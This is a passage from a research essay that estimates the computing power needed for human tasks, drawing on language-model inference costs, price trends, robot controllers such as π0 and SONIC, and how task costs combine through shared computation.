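|---|---|---|---|
| Input the model has already read | 89.9% | about 0% | 26.8% |
| New input | 6.6% | 65% | 19.6% |
| Output | 3.6% | 35% | 53.6% |

New input accounts for about two-thirds of this arithmetic but only a fifth of the bill. Multiplying all the tokens by two FLOP per parameter would overestimate the arithmetic about tenfold.

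Prices also vary for reasons unrelated to the model, while the arithmetic per token stays the same. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found one model on sale at three prices at launch: a discount from its developer, the ordinary price, and the price resellers charged. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) excluded prices of zero from its data because they were probably promotions. It also found that some prices rose as cheaper providers dropped old models.

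A closed model's speed also gives a clue to its size. To write a token, a model has to fetch all its active parameters from memory. If each occupies one byte and a chip can fetch 3e12 bytes a second, a model that writes 100 tokens a second on one chip can have at most 3e10 active parameters. But companies spread large models over many chips and don't say how many, so the limit could be ten times higher or more. Some also use a small model to draft several tokens for the large one to check together, in which case this calculation doesn't hold. One can also use the size of an open model of similar quality, but then the estimate describes the open model.

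### Why every figure needs a date

GPT-3 (2020) needs about 1e12 FLOP/s to produce three tokens a second. Mistral Large 4 needs about a third of that and writes far better. An estimate made in 2020 would have been right for the systems of the time but much too high for what conversation requires. Each figure should therefore carry the date of the system it is based on, since the same task may need much less computing power a year later.

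Researchers have mostly measured this fall in dollars, and they disagree about its speed. Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that could reach a given score on one of six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. For other scores and benchmarks, the fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

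Gundlach and colleagues calculated the price of running a whole test, rather than just the price per token, by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by its price per token. Their data ran from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that offered the best combination of price and score, the price of reaching a given score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. For software engineering, they had only 13 price records of this kind, and the 90% interval for the yearly fall ran from 0.7-fold (a price rise) to 32-fold.

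A later estimate from Epoch AI, in September 2026, is 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, the study behind the figure also examines the cost of completing tasks, using the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token limit that reaches each level of performance.

Zhu himself asked how the list price of a given level of capability changed across the models on sale, which makes his estimate a kind of inflation statistic. It doesn't measure what buyers actually paid after discounts, and it doesn't give popular models more weight. He combined many benchmarks into one capability score, θ, for each model and fitted an equation of this form to prices from January 2025 to July 2026:

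log(price per token) = α + β × θ + δₜ

The term δₜ varies by month and tracks the price of a fixed level of capability. It fell by 0.51 a year, which means the price fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

| Estimate | What it follows | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, six benchmarks | Cheapest price per token for a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Cheapest way to complete tasks at a given level | 13-fold |
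| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running a whole test, best-value models | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu | Price per token for a given capability, all models on sale | 1.7-fold |

Part of the disagreement comes from reasoning models, which can be cheap per token but expensive per answer because they write so many tokens. Epoch AI's price per token doesn't account for this, and Epoch AI later described its own page as less than ideal evidence for that reason. Zhu's main figure is also per token. He tried to estimate a price per completed task, but he had token counts from only one occasion, in the summer of 2026, and his results didn't show whether that price had risen or fallen.

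How fast the price falls also depends on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching the highest scores on the science questions fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A score that only the newest models can reach tends to start out very expensive, so its price has more room to fall.

The estimates also differ in whether they follow the cheapest model or the average one. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that were not the best value, their figure for the science questions dropped from 5.3-fold to 3.8-fold. This can't explain the whole gap, because when Zhu followed the cheapest models above two levels of capability, their prices still fell only 1.6-fold and 2.3-fold a year. The period studied may explain some of the rest. In Zhu's data, the whole fall took place in 2025, half of it in two months, and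 there was no clear change between January and July 2026. A yearly rate fitted to such uneven data is a weak basis for predicting the next year.

Finally, a benchmark score may not always indicate the same ability, because models sometimes train on the questions later used to test them. A small model that has done so can match an older model's score without matching its ability. Zhu looked for signs of this in nine of the benchmarks that anchor his capability scale and found them in six, though he notes that these signs could have other causes. Removing the six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of the models, but in one version of his calculation it reduced the yearly fall from 59% to 32%. Epoch AI raises a related worry that small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks but tend to be less dependable elsewhere.

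### Cheaper hardware or fewer operations?

The price of using a model can fall because chips get cheaper, because sellers accept less profit, or because the model does less arithmetic. Only the last changes an estimate in FLOP/s.

Epoch AI's price data include several models with published sizes, and comparing two of them shows how far price and arithmetic can diverge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021. In September 2024 a version of Llama 3.2, from Meta, scored 64% for $0.08. It has about 3 billion parameters, where GPT-3 has 175 billion:

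| | GPT-3 (2021) | Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | Total fall | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $60 | $0.08 | 750-fold | 10-fold |
| FLOP per token | 3.5e11 | 6e9 | 58-fold | 4-fold |

Cheaper hardware, lower margins and better use of the chips must account for the remaining factor of 13. Assuming that the amount of arithmetic falls in line with price would therefore overestimate the fall in FLOP by a factor of 13 after less than three years. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models on one exam, and Llama's training data may have included similar questions.

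Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes across many models. To limit the effect of profit margins, they used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so that competition should keep prices close to the cost of the hardware. For the best-value open models, the price of a given score fell about 4.6-fold a year on the science questions and 4.7-fold on competition mathematics. They then divided by 1.43 for cheaper chips:

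4.6 ÷ 1.43 ≈ 3.2

They conclude that algorithms account for roughly a 3-fold fall each year. A newer estimate of the hardware trend hardly changes this. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023, and dividing the total yearly fall by 1.49 gives 3.1. The statistical uncertainty is larger than this change, as the 90% interval for the science questions runs from about 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

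The result also depends on looking only at the best-value models. For all open-weight models, the same calculation on the science questions gives 0.85, which means no measurable improvement. The best-value models are the relevant ones for a task-by-task estimate, because the aim is to find a system that can do the task with little computing power, but their rate of improvement doesn't apply to models in general.

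A 3-fold fall in price after these adjustments also doesn't necessarily mean a 3-fold fall in FLOP. Some software improvements use memory better without reducing arithmetic. Having a small model draft tokens for a large one lowers the price but adds arithmetic. Better memory and faster links between chips also lower the price without reducing arithmetic, and a figure for arithmetic per dollar leaves them out. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a study from November 2026 which found that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' arithmetic capacity had grown only 2.6-fold. On those figures, each unit of arithmetic capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. Gundlach and colleagues' method would count any such gain as an improvement in algorithms.

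Although old abilities get cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the best available model on a test rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer. The first system to manage a task is therefore likely to use much more computation than the task needs. On FrontierMath, for example, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million.

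That saving can't be converted into FLOP, because neither model's size is known. The number of tokens fell about 9-fold, but Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell only about 3-fold, because each token of GPT-5.2 cost more. The FLOP also fell about 3-fold if the higher price reflects a larger model, but may have fallen about 9-fold if OpenAI simply charged more.

### What does a measured cost prove?

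If a system meets the specification, its computing power is enough for the task, even if a later system needs less. For example, GPT-3's 3.5e11 FLOP per token is still sufficient for its exam score, although Llama's results show that it isn't necessary.

The harder part is showing that the system matches people. Benchmarks make this look easier than it is. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its staff's work, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on its capabilities index. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. So a figure for an hour-long mathematics problem, such as the 1.4e12 FLOP/s above, can't be used as an estimate for an hour of a researcher's job, even if the model solves the problem every time.

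A model's failure at a task proves less about how much computing power the task needs than a success would. A better-trained model of the same size as those six might meet the standard, so Epoch AI's result doesn't show that its staff's work needs more computing power than the six models use.

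## What does it cost to compute movement and the handling of objects?

The formula for mental tasks, c = F ÷ t, also works for physical tasks if we count only the brain's work and not the body's. When someone folds a shirt, the brain works out where the cloth is, where to grip it and how to move the arms. Muscles then do the lifting, as motors do in a robot. The estimate therefore excludes the electricity that drives a robot's motors.

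A robot moves by repeating a loop. Its sensors measure things such as the angle of each joint and the tilt of the body, and cameras may add pictures. A program uses these measurements to estimate what the body and its surroundings are doing, chooses the next movement and sends it to the motors. The computing power is therefore:

c = FLOP per pass × passes per second

The rate matters because the body keeps moving while the program computes. A standing person is roughly like a pole balanced on its end. If the centre of mass is one metre above the ankles, then once a fall has begun, the person's lean grows by about 6% in 20 milliseconds, the gap between passes at 50 hertz (Hz, or times per second), and by about 87% in 200 milliseconds, the gap at 5 Hz. *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026) reports that a four-legged robot with a controller trained at 50 Hz performed better when the controller ran at 100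 Hz than at 50 Hz. Doubling the rate also doubles the FLOP/s.

### What the body does without the brain

The spinal cord makes some corrections to movement before the brain can respond. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the stretched muscle sends a signal to the spinal cord, which makes the muscle contract. Cats with a severed spinal cord can still step on a moving treadmill. The shape of a limb also reduces the computation needed. A leg swings forward partly like a pendulum, and engineers have built two-legged machines that walk down a gentle slope with no motor or computer.

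Many robots have something similar. In *No More Marching* (2025), a small network chooses a target angle for each of a robot's 20 joints 50 times a second, and a simple controller at each joint pulls it towards the target 1,000 times a second. Such controllers usually compute:

torque = a × (target angle − actual angle) − b × joint speed

With a and b fixed, the joint behaves like a spring with a damper. The formula takes four operations, so running it 1,000 times per second for 20 joints needs about 4 × 20 × 1,000 = 8e4 FLOP/s. The spinal cord arguably does this work rather than the brain, but the amount is too small to affect the estimate. Differences between bodies are a larger problem, because a robot with stiff limbs and hard fingers may have to compute things that a person's tendons and soft fingertips make unnecessary.

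### Walking and balance

*Accelerating and Scaling MPC-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2026) describes a typical small controller for a humanoid robot. On each pass it takes in 98 numbers, including the joints' angles and speeds, the body's tilt, and the speed and direction that an operator has requested. Three layers of 512, 256 and 128 artificial neurons turn these into targets for 29 joints. The number of connections is:

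98 × 512 + 512 × 256 + 256 × 128 + 128 × 29 ≈ 218,000

Each connection takes two FLOP, as in a language model, so running the controller at 50 Hz takes about 2.2e7 FLOP/s. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) uses an even smaller controller, with three layers of 128 neurons, to control 12 joints with about 4e6 FLOP/s.

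Larger controllers can do more. In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 42 million parameters to make a humanoid copy recorded human movements. The humanoid can run, crawl and box, and the network needs about 4e9 FLOP/s at 50 Hz. On a real robot, it completed 123 of 124 test movements. In simulation, it failed on 0.4% of movements of kinds it had not trained on, while a version with 1.2 million parameters, which uses 1/35 as much computation, failed on 2%.

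*Introducing Helix 02*, an announcement from the humanoid robot maker Figure, describes a balance network with only 10 million parameters. But the network runs at 1,000 Hz, so it needs about 2e10 FLOP/s, five times as much as *SONIC*'s network.

The computing power needed depends on the control method as well as the rate. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) compares a trained network that runs at 50 Hz with a conventional controller that solves an optimisation problem on every pass. The conventional controller takes less time per pass but has to run at 500 Hz. The robot controlled by the network reached a top speed of 0.18 metres per second, whereas people normally walk at about 1.4.

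None of these figures covers everything a person does while walking. The small humanoid controller has no camera, and an operator tells it where to go. *SONIC*'s network follows a movement that a person or another program supplies. The real robot's feet were off by 54 millimetres on average, compared with 29 in simulation. An error of that size may be fine on a flat floor, but not on stepping stones. A machine that had to find its own footholds on a rocky path would also need vision, which takes much more computation.

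### Handling objects

Robots that handle everyday objects increasingly use vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One of the best known is π0, from the company Physical Intelligence. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) list π0's parts and model how fast various chips could run it.

On each pass, π0 receives three camera images and an instruction such as "fold the shirt". One part, with 400 million parameters, converts the images into 768 tokens. A language model with 2 billion parameters processes these together with 32 tokens of instruction. A third part, with 300 million parameters, starts from random numbers and refines them ten times into the next 50 movements of two arms. Ignoring attention, the arithmetic is:

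| Part of π0 | Calculation | FLOP per pass |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 2 × 4e8 × 768 | 6e11 |
| Images and instruction together | 2 × 2e9 × 800 | 3.2e12 |
| Movements | 2 × 3e8 × 50 × 10 | 3e11 |
| Total | | 4.1e12 |

Most of the work is in interpreting the scene, and choosing the movements takes only about 7%.

The FLOP/s needed depend on how often the model processes new camera images. If the robot makes 50 movements a second and carries out 25 before making a new plan, π0 runs twice a second and needs about 8e12 FLOP/s. Jiang and colleagues consider 10 Hz acceptable for reacting to a changing scene and 100 Hz high performance. At those rates, π0 would need 4e13 and 4e14 FLOP/s. The lowest rate is enough for folding a shirt lying on a table but too slow for catching a ball.

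Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a successor with about 5 billion parameters: 4 billion for images and language and 860 million for movements, which it refines in five steps. If it also processes 800 tokens, each pass takes:

2 × 4e9 × 800 + 2 × 8.6e8 × 50 × 5 ≈ 6.8e12 FLOP

The robot carries out 15 or 25 movements before the next plan, which at 50 movements a second gives 1.4e13 to 2.3e13 FLOP/s. The timing is consistent with this estimate. The simplest version takes 38 milliseconds on an H100, a datacentre chip that performs at most about 1e15 FLOP/s, so a pass can't use more than about 3.8e13 FLOP. Adding pictures of the goal and memory of earlier images raises the time to as much as 127 milliseconds.

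Those goal pictures come from a separate model, which generates images of how the scene should look a few seconds later. It has 14 billion parameters but uses 7 billion for any one token, and it processes nearly 10,000 tokens in each of 25 steps:

2 × 7e9 × 1e4 × 25 = 3.5e15 FLOP

Making new pictures every four seconds would take about 9e14 FLOP/s, roughly 40 to 60 times as much as the model that moves the arms uses.

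The first version of Helix, from 2025, handles objects without generating pictures and needs a similar amount of computation. Figure's *Helix* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that interprets the scene at 7 to 9 Hz and an 80-million-parameter network that controls the upper body at 200 Hz. If the larger model processes about 290 image and instruction tokens per update, it needs roughly 3e13 FLOP/s. The smaller network adds at least 3e10 FLOP/s, and probably far more, because it applies the same parameters to many parts of each image.

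| System | What it controls | Parameters | Passes per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest walking controller | 12 joints | 40,000 | 50 | 4e6 |
| Small humanoid controller | 29 joints | 218,000 | 50 | 2e7 |
| SONIC | Whole body, copying movements | 42 million | 50 | 4e9 |
| Helix 02, balance network | Whole body | 10 million | 1,000 | 2e10 |
| π0 | Two arms | 2.7 billion | 2 to 10 | 8e12 to 4e13 |
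| π0.7 | Two arms | 5 billion | 2 to 3.3 | 1.4e13 to 2.3e13 |
| π0.7 with goal pictures | Two arms | 19 billion | As above, plus pictures every 4 seconds | about 9e14 |

By these figures, walking takes less computing power than the 3e11 FLOP/s that Mistral Large 4 needs for a conversation, and handling objects takes much more.

### The robot's own computer

A mobile robot may have to carry its computer, and many designers use NVIDIA's Jetson Thor for this. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) gives Thor's speed as 2.5e14 FLOP/s, while the figures from Jiang and colleagues imply about 4e14. Either is more than enough for any of the walking controllers. Jiang and colleagues estimate that Thor could run π0 at 19 Hz, which would take about 8e13 FLOP/s, or a fifth to a third of its capacity.

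Memory bandwidth limits Thor's speed. In the lunar rover paper, the best possible time for one pass of the rover's model is 340 milliseconds on Thor and 108 on a desktop RTX 5090 graphics card, even though Thor can perform slightly more arithmetic per second. The desktop card can fetch 1,792 gigabytes a second from memory, and Thor only 273. Smaller models ease the problem. *TurboVLA* (2026) runs at 32 Hz on a consumer graphics card and uses under 1 gigabyte of memory, compared with about 5 for π0.

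### How close are the robots to human performance?

π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training, such as folding laundry or making espresso, but only 60% to 80% of the time on unfamiliar tasks or with an unfamiliar robot. In one test, Ai and colleagues had it fold a T-shirt with a pair of heavy industrial arms that it had never used for laundry. It succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten experienced human operators, who steered the same arms by remote control and had never folded a shirt with them, succeeded in 80.6% of theirs.

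The match is weaker evidence than it sounds about how much computing power the human task needs, because the operators were working through an awkward machine without practice. Almost any adult can fold a shirt by hand more reliably than they did. The version of π0.7 in this test also used the generated goal pictures, so the relevant computing power is about 9e14 FLOP/s, even though the model that moved the arms needed only about 1e13 FLOP/s or less.

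People also have a large advantage in touch. π0.7 works from cameras and the positions of the robot's joints, and its robots have simple two-fingered grippers. Helix 02 has fingertip sensors that can detect a force of three grams. Figure shows it picking a pill out of a box and pushing exactly 5 millilitres from a syringe, but gives no success rates for these tasks.

Long chores are harder still. π0.7 couldn't follow a single instruction to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, which takes up to five minutes. It could do much of the job when a person coached it through each step, and a second model trained on such coaching could replace the person. Helix 02 unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a four-minute sequence of 61 actions, but The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the dishes were plastic and that Figure did not disclose how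 many attempts the video took.

Small failure rates add up over a long chore. If each of 61 actions succeeds 99% of the time and the robot can't recover from a mistake, it completes the whole chore about 54% of the time (0.99⁶¹). To reach 94%, it needs 99.9% reliability on each action. Real robots can correct some of their mistakes, but their success rate on short tasks is still a poor guide to how well they would do an evening's housework.

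### Moravec's paradox

Multiplying ten-digit numbers is hard for people and easy for computers, while picking up a cup is the reverse. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox, after Hans Moravec, who also estimated the brain's computing power by scaling up from the retina. He attributed the paradox to evolution, since natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve sight and movement but very little time to improve abstract reasoning.

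Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, thinks a skill's age alone doesn't explain how hard it is for computers. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He argues that a skill must also have strongly affected survival and reproduction. Communicating well gives an animal little advantage if those around it communicate badly, whereas seeing and moving well helps regardless. He doesn't think evolution stored these skills directly in the genes, because by his figures the genome holds about 400 megabytes and the brain's connections about 100 million megabytes. Evolution could only have improved the brain's general design and the way it learns, along with organs such as the eyes.

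One can express what this means for running costs with a rough formula:

c ≈ B × s × e

B is the brain's computing power, s is the share of it that a task uses, and e is the brain's efficiency at the task compared with a program's. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by hand takes about 200 simple operations. A person who needs five minutes for it performs less than one useful operation a second, so if B is 1e15 FLOP/s, e is tiny. Moravec guessed that e was 1/30 for Kasparov playing chess. For a skill that evolution has refined, e might be close to 1, or higher if the brain's method is better than any known program. With the same B and an s of 10%, a machine would need about 1e14 FLOP/s or more to match such a skill.

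On a list of human tasks, the ones that take the most computation may therefore be those that no machine can yet do. Erdil expects plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons to be among the last workers machines replace, because their work demands so much dexterity. A plumber can loosen a corroded nut behind a sink by touch. No robot can reliably do this, so nobody can count the FLOP it takes, and leaving the entry blank would count it as zero. One could estimate the FLOP from the brain instead, but the result would then not be independent of brain estimates.

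However, the paradox is about how hard it is to build a machine with a given skill, not how much computing power the finished machine uses. Walking is much older than language, yet walking controllers need far fewer FLOP/s than language models. A Cray-1 supercomputer from 1976, with a peak of about 1.6e8 FLOP/s, had enough arithmetic capacity for the small humanoid controller, but nobody at the time knew how to produce the controller. Erdil attributes the brain's advantage to better algorithms, and once engineers find a better algorithm, a task can require little computing power.

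### Is computing power what holds robots back?

Many roboticists would say that their machines lack data and good hardware, not computing power. Language models could learn from the internet, but no comparable store of recorded movements exists. According to Figure, teaching a robot one new behaviour has normally taken thousands of demonstrations or hours of work by an expert programmer. Robots can practise walking in simulation. The controller with three layers of 128 neurons trained on nearly 2 billion simulated steps, or about 15 months of continuous movement. Cloth, food and corroded nuts are much harder to simulate than walking.

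To test the effect of data, Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied 20% of its robot data and another without a random 20%. The first did much worse on unfamiliar tasks, although both had the same amount of data and needed the same computing power to run. Their shirt-folding test also suggests that hardware matters, because the human operators failed about one time in five. Inexperience with the robot's arms explains some of those failures, but a shortage of computing power can't, since the operators were using their whole brains.

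Other evidence suggests that more computation helps. Generating π0.7's goal pictures takes dozens of times as much computation as generating its movements, but the pictures improved its shirt folding. They were essential when the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, the reverse of what it had done in training. Jiang and colleagues note that larger models tend to be more accurate, but estimate that Thor could run a 17-billion-parameter version of π0 only about twice a second. Designers who want quick reactions from an onboard computer therefore have to choose small models.

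That limit applies less to robots that can use a computer elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a datacentre chip connected by fast WiFi could run π0 at about 120 Hz. π0.7 runs on datacentre chips and still has trouble with unfamiliar tasks. There is a strong case that data and training were the main obstacle for walking, but both data and computation seem to matter for handling objects. If better data alone would make a robot as good as a person, it might need little more than today's 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s. The figure could be far higher if that takes larger models that also react faster.

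### How much of the brain is for movement?

Without a robot that does the task, we have to estimate how much of the brain a person uses for movement. The cerebellum is the obvious place to look. By Carlsmith's figures, it has about 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass. Most of its neurons are tiny granule cells with only a few inputs each, while a typical neuron in the cortex has thousands.

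If the whole brain performs the equivalent of 1e15 FLOP/s, the cerebellum accounts for 8e14 FLOP/s by neuron count or 1e14 FLOP/s by mass. Either figure could overestimate the computation needed for movement, because the cerebellum also contributes to other abilities, such as language, or underestimate it, because several other regions, including the motor cortex, help control movement.

Working in the opposite direction, from a robot to the brain, gives an absurdly low answer. Suppose *SONIC*'s network, at 4e9 FLOP/s, did everything the cerebellum does. Scaling up by mass would put the whole brain at 4e10 FLOP/s. Scaling by neuron count would put it at 5e9, less than the 1e10 that EfficientNet-B2 uses to label ten photographs a second. Either the cerebellum does far more than keep a body upright and make it follow a given movement, or it uses vastly more computation for that job than a robot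 needs. We can't tell which from the cerebellum's size, because size doesn't show how much useful work each neuron does.

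## Do the costs of separate tasks add up to the cost of a person?

Mistral Large 4 can hold a conversation and the robot model π0 can fold a shirt, but neither can do both, as a person does with one brain. To estimate the computing power equivalent to a person, we have to combine the figures for separate machines, and there are three ways to do it.

If people did only one task at a time, a computer big enough for the most demanding task could do all the others in turn. The total would be the largest single cost:

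C = max cᵢ

People also do some things together, such as walking, carrying a cup and talking. A computer that has to keep up with all of these needs enough computing power for the whole set, S:

C = Σ cᵢ, for the tasks i in S

Adding up the computing power for every task on the list gives the highest estimate. It is the amount someone would need to do all the tasks at once, such as sitting an exam while playing the violin and unloading a dishwasher. Nobody can do that, so the total is too high for a person unless the estimates for individual tasks leave something out.

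We want to know the computing power needed for the most demanding set of tasks that a person really does at once. Nobody seems to have worked out which set that is, but it is probably small. For example, many drivers chat on an empty road but stop talking at a difficult junction.

The computing rates of consecutive steps don't add up either. Suppose a cook spends a minute planning a meal, which takes 3e12 FLOP/s, and then a minute chopping vegetables, which takes 8e12. A computer needs 8e12 FLOP/s to keep pace throughout, and uses 5.5e12 on average. Adding the two rates gives 1.1e13, more than the computer needs at any point.

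The target is one person, which also makes a large difference to the sum. Carlsmith says that his figure need not be enough for a "superbrain" that combines everybody's best skills, including Einstein's at physics. If each of the 900 or so occupations in the O*NET database took 3e11 FLOP/s, they would add up to 2.7e14 FLOP/s.

It makes much less difference to the maximum, because a computer that can run the most demanding job can run the others one at a time. One person's hardest skill is also unlikely to need vastly more computing power than another's. Carlsmith cites estimates that brain size varies up to twofold among normal people, which is small compared with the uncertainty in his figures.

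### Work that tasks share

Suppose a list has three tasks. Task A takes 1.0e12 FLOP/s, task B takes 0.4e12 and task C takes 0.1e12. Both A and B begin with a visual stage that takes 0.3e12:

| Task | Visual stage | Everything else | Total (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3e12 | 0.7e12 | 1.0e12 |
| B | 0.3e12 | 0.1e12 | 0.4e12 |
| C | – | 0.1e12 | 0.1e12 |

The simple sum is 1.5e12. If A and B can use the same visual stage, it needs to run only once, so doing all three tasks together takes 1.2e12. Doing them one at a time takes 1.0e12.

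Two tasks can share a stage of processing only if they need the same work done on the same input. A cyclist who steers through traffic while looking out for a friend has to find the edges and surfaces in the same view of the street for both tasks. People have only one pair of eyes, so their visual tasks can probably share much of this work. But someone who reads a letter while listening to a phone message takes in two separate inputs. Both tasks use the person's knowledge of English, so a machine could store that knowledge once, but it would still have to process two streams of words.

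How much work a machine can share between tasks also depends on its design. On each pass, π0 uses about 6e11 of its 4.1e12 FLOP to convert camera images into tokens. Only this part, about 15% of the pass, is easy to share between two tasks in the same scene, because it doesn't depend on the instruction. The next stage takes 3.2e12 FLOP and processes the images and the instruction together, so π0 would have to run it twice for two separate instructions, even though much of the work is still interpreting the same scene.

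### How finely the list divides the tasks

Suppose someone replaces task B with five smaller tasks. Each does a fifth of B's non-visual work, or 0.02e12, but anyone who measures it separately has to include the visual stage too. Each smaller task therefore requires 0.32e12, and the five together require 1.6e12. The sum for the whole list rises from 1.5e12 to 2.7e12, even though the person does exactly what they did before.

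If B has m parts, the sum in units of 1e12 FLOP/s is:

1.0 + 0.1 + (0.3 × m + 0.1) = 1.2 + 0.3 × m

With 50 parts the sum would be 16.2e12. The division has no natural limit, since "recognise a cup" can become "recognise a blue cup", "recognise a cup from above" and so on. A simple sum therefore depends partly on how finely somebody divided the tasks.

Dividing tasks finely can make the maximum too low, as well as making the sum too high. Suppose someone divides task A into seven parts, each with the visual stage and a seventh of the other work. Each part takes 0.4e12, so the largest figure on the list falls from 1.0e12 to 0.4e12. But a person doing A needs all seven parts at the same time, which still takes 1.0e12.

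Counting pieces of work instead of tasks avoids both errors. For a set of tasks S that a person does together, the cost is:

C(S) = Σ w + k

Here w is the computation required for each distinct piece of work that the set needs, counted once, and k is any extra computation needed to coordinate the tasks. In the example, the pieces are the visual stage (0.3e12), the rest of A (0.7e12), the rest of B (0.1e12) and C (0.1e12). They add up to 1.2e12 however many parts A or B has.

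Nobody has a list of the distinct pieces that make up real tasks, but sometimes one can see that one entry contains another. EfficientNet-B2 labels a picture with about 1e9 FLOP. Carlsmith mentions a more demanding program, EfficientDet-D7, which finds and labels several objects in a picture with about 3e11 FLOP, or 300 times as much. A list that included both tasks would count some of the same work twice. The error would be small here, because the smaller program adds only a third of one per cent. Double counting inflates the total most when many entries need similar amounts of computation.

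### Do networks that learn many tasks reuse their parts?

The visual stage in the example is invented, but researchers have looked for shared work in real networks. In 2019 Yang and colleagues trained one network to do 20 related tasks and found clusters of artificial neurons that seemed to support parts common to several of them. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024), Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo investigated how such networks share work between tasks.

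The networks were recurrent, meaning that each state depends partly on the one before it. In a typical task, the network received a direction on a circle as input, had to retain it for a while after the input disappeared, and then had to output the same direction. Another task was identical except that the network had to output the opposite direction. A separate input specified the task.

Driscoll and colleagues found that a network trained on two tasks used one mechanism to store a direction for both. The mechanism was a ring of stable patterns of activity, with each point representing a direction. The network's activity took a different route to the ring in each task, so that it arrived at the correct response. They also found that networks trained on 15 tasks reused mechanisms for memory, categorisation and delayed responses. Disabling a cluster of units impaired only some kinds of performance.

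Training apparently tends to produce shared solutions even when a network has plenty of room for separate ones. Driscoll and colleagues tested whether sharing depends on a shortage of parts. Networks nearly ten times as large, with no random noise, still shared their mechanisms.

We can work out what this means for computing power from the size of the network. The two-task network had 256 units, each connected to all the others and itself, along with 20 inputs and three outputs:

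256 × 256 + 20 × 256 + 3 × 256 ≈ 71,000 connections

At two FLOP per connection, each step takes about 1.4e5 FLOP. Driscoll and colleagues also trained a 256-unit network on a single task, and it uses the same amount per step. Adding the FLOP for two single-task networks would give twice what the combined network uses. A later paper, *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), fits 11 tasks into one 256-unit network, with more than 95% accuracy on each. Estimating each of those tasks from its own 256-unit network and adding the results would give a total about 11 times too high. The error could be smaller, because a network that does only one simple task might not need 256 units.

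The 2026 paper also shows why it is hard to measure sharing by looking at individual units. For two tasks, A and B, it compares how much a unit's activity varies in each:

score = (variance in A − variance in B) ÷ (variance in A + variance in B)

A unit that is active in only one of the tasks scores +1 or −1, and one whose activity varies equally in both scores 0. For one pair of tasks, 74% of units counted as specialised, with scores above 0.5 or below −0.5. When the network used a different function to convert each unit's input into its activity, only 30% were specialised. Both versions performed all 11 tasks well with the same number of units and almost the same arithmetic. The percentage of specialised units therefore doesn't measure how much computation the tasks could save by sharing.

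Some tasks have much less in common than others. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* analyses 20 networks, each trained on five kinds of choice. Four of the tasks produced largely overlapping patterns of activity, although the choice among three options needed an extra dimension to represent the third. The fifth task produced an almost separate pattern. It presented the options one after another, so the network had to remember the earlier one. All five tasks still ran on the same units. When a network like this does one task at a time, even tasks with nothing in common don't add to its FLOP/s, which depends on how many connections it has.

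### Does the brain reuse its work?

Many everyday activities seem to share parts. *Cognitive Control*, a review, describes the view that people build tasks from components they can recombine. Making coffee and making tea both involve filling something with water, and typing a text message on a phone may use the same mental representations as typing an email.

Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, looked for such components in two monkeys. The monkeys saw an object that varied in shape and colour, and reported their judgement by looking towards one of four targets. In one task they judged the shape and looked along one diagonal, and in another they judged the colour and looked along the other diagonal. The third task combined the colour judgement with the first diagonal. Estimating the three tasks separately would count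 six pieces of work, a judgement and a movement for each task, although only four are different.

The researchers recorded neurons in five brain regions. They trained a program to read the object's colour from activity in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, during one colour task. The program could also read the colour during the other task, which suggests that the monkeys represented it similarly in both. This worked less well in three other regions and failed in the fifth, the striatum, although colour information was present there too. All five regions represented the direction of the eye movement similarly across tasks.

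So the monkeys' brains seem to share some work between tasks but not all of it. In the earlier example, subtracting the full visual stage for every pair of tasks would make the total too low. Carlsmith cites a similar result for sound from Kell and colleagues (2018), who trained networks to recognise both speech and music. The best network processed all sounds together in its early stages, then split into separate pathways for speech and music. An estimate for such a network would count the early stages once and add the two pathways separately.

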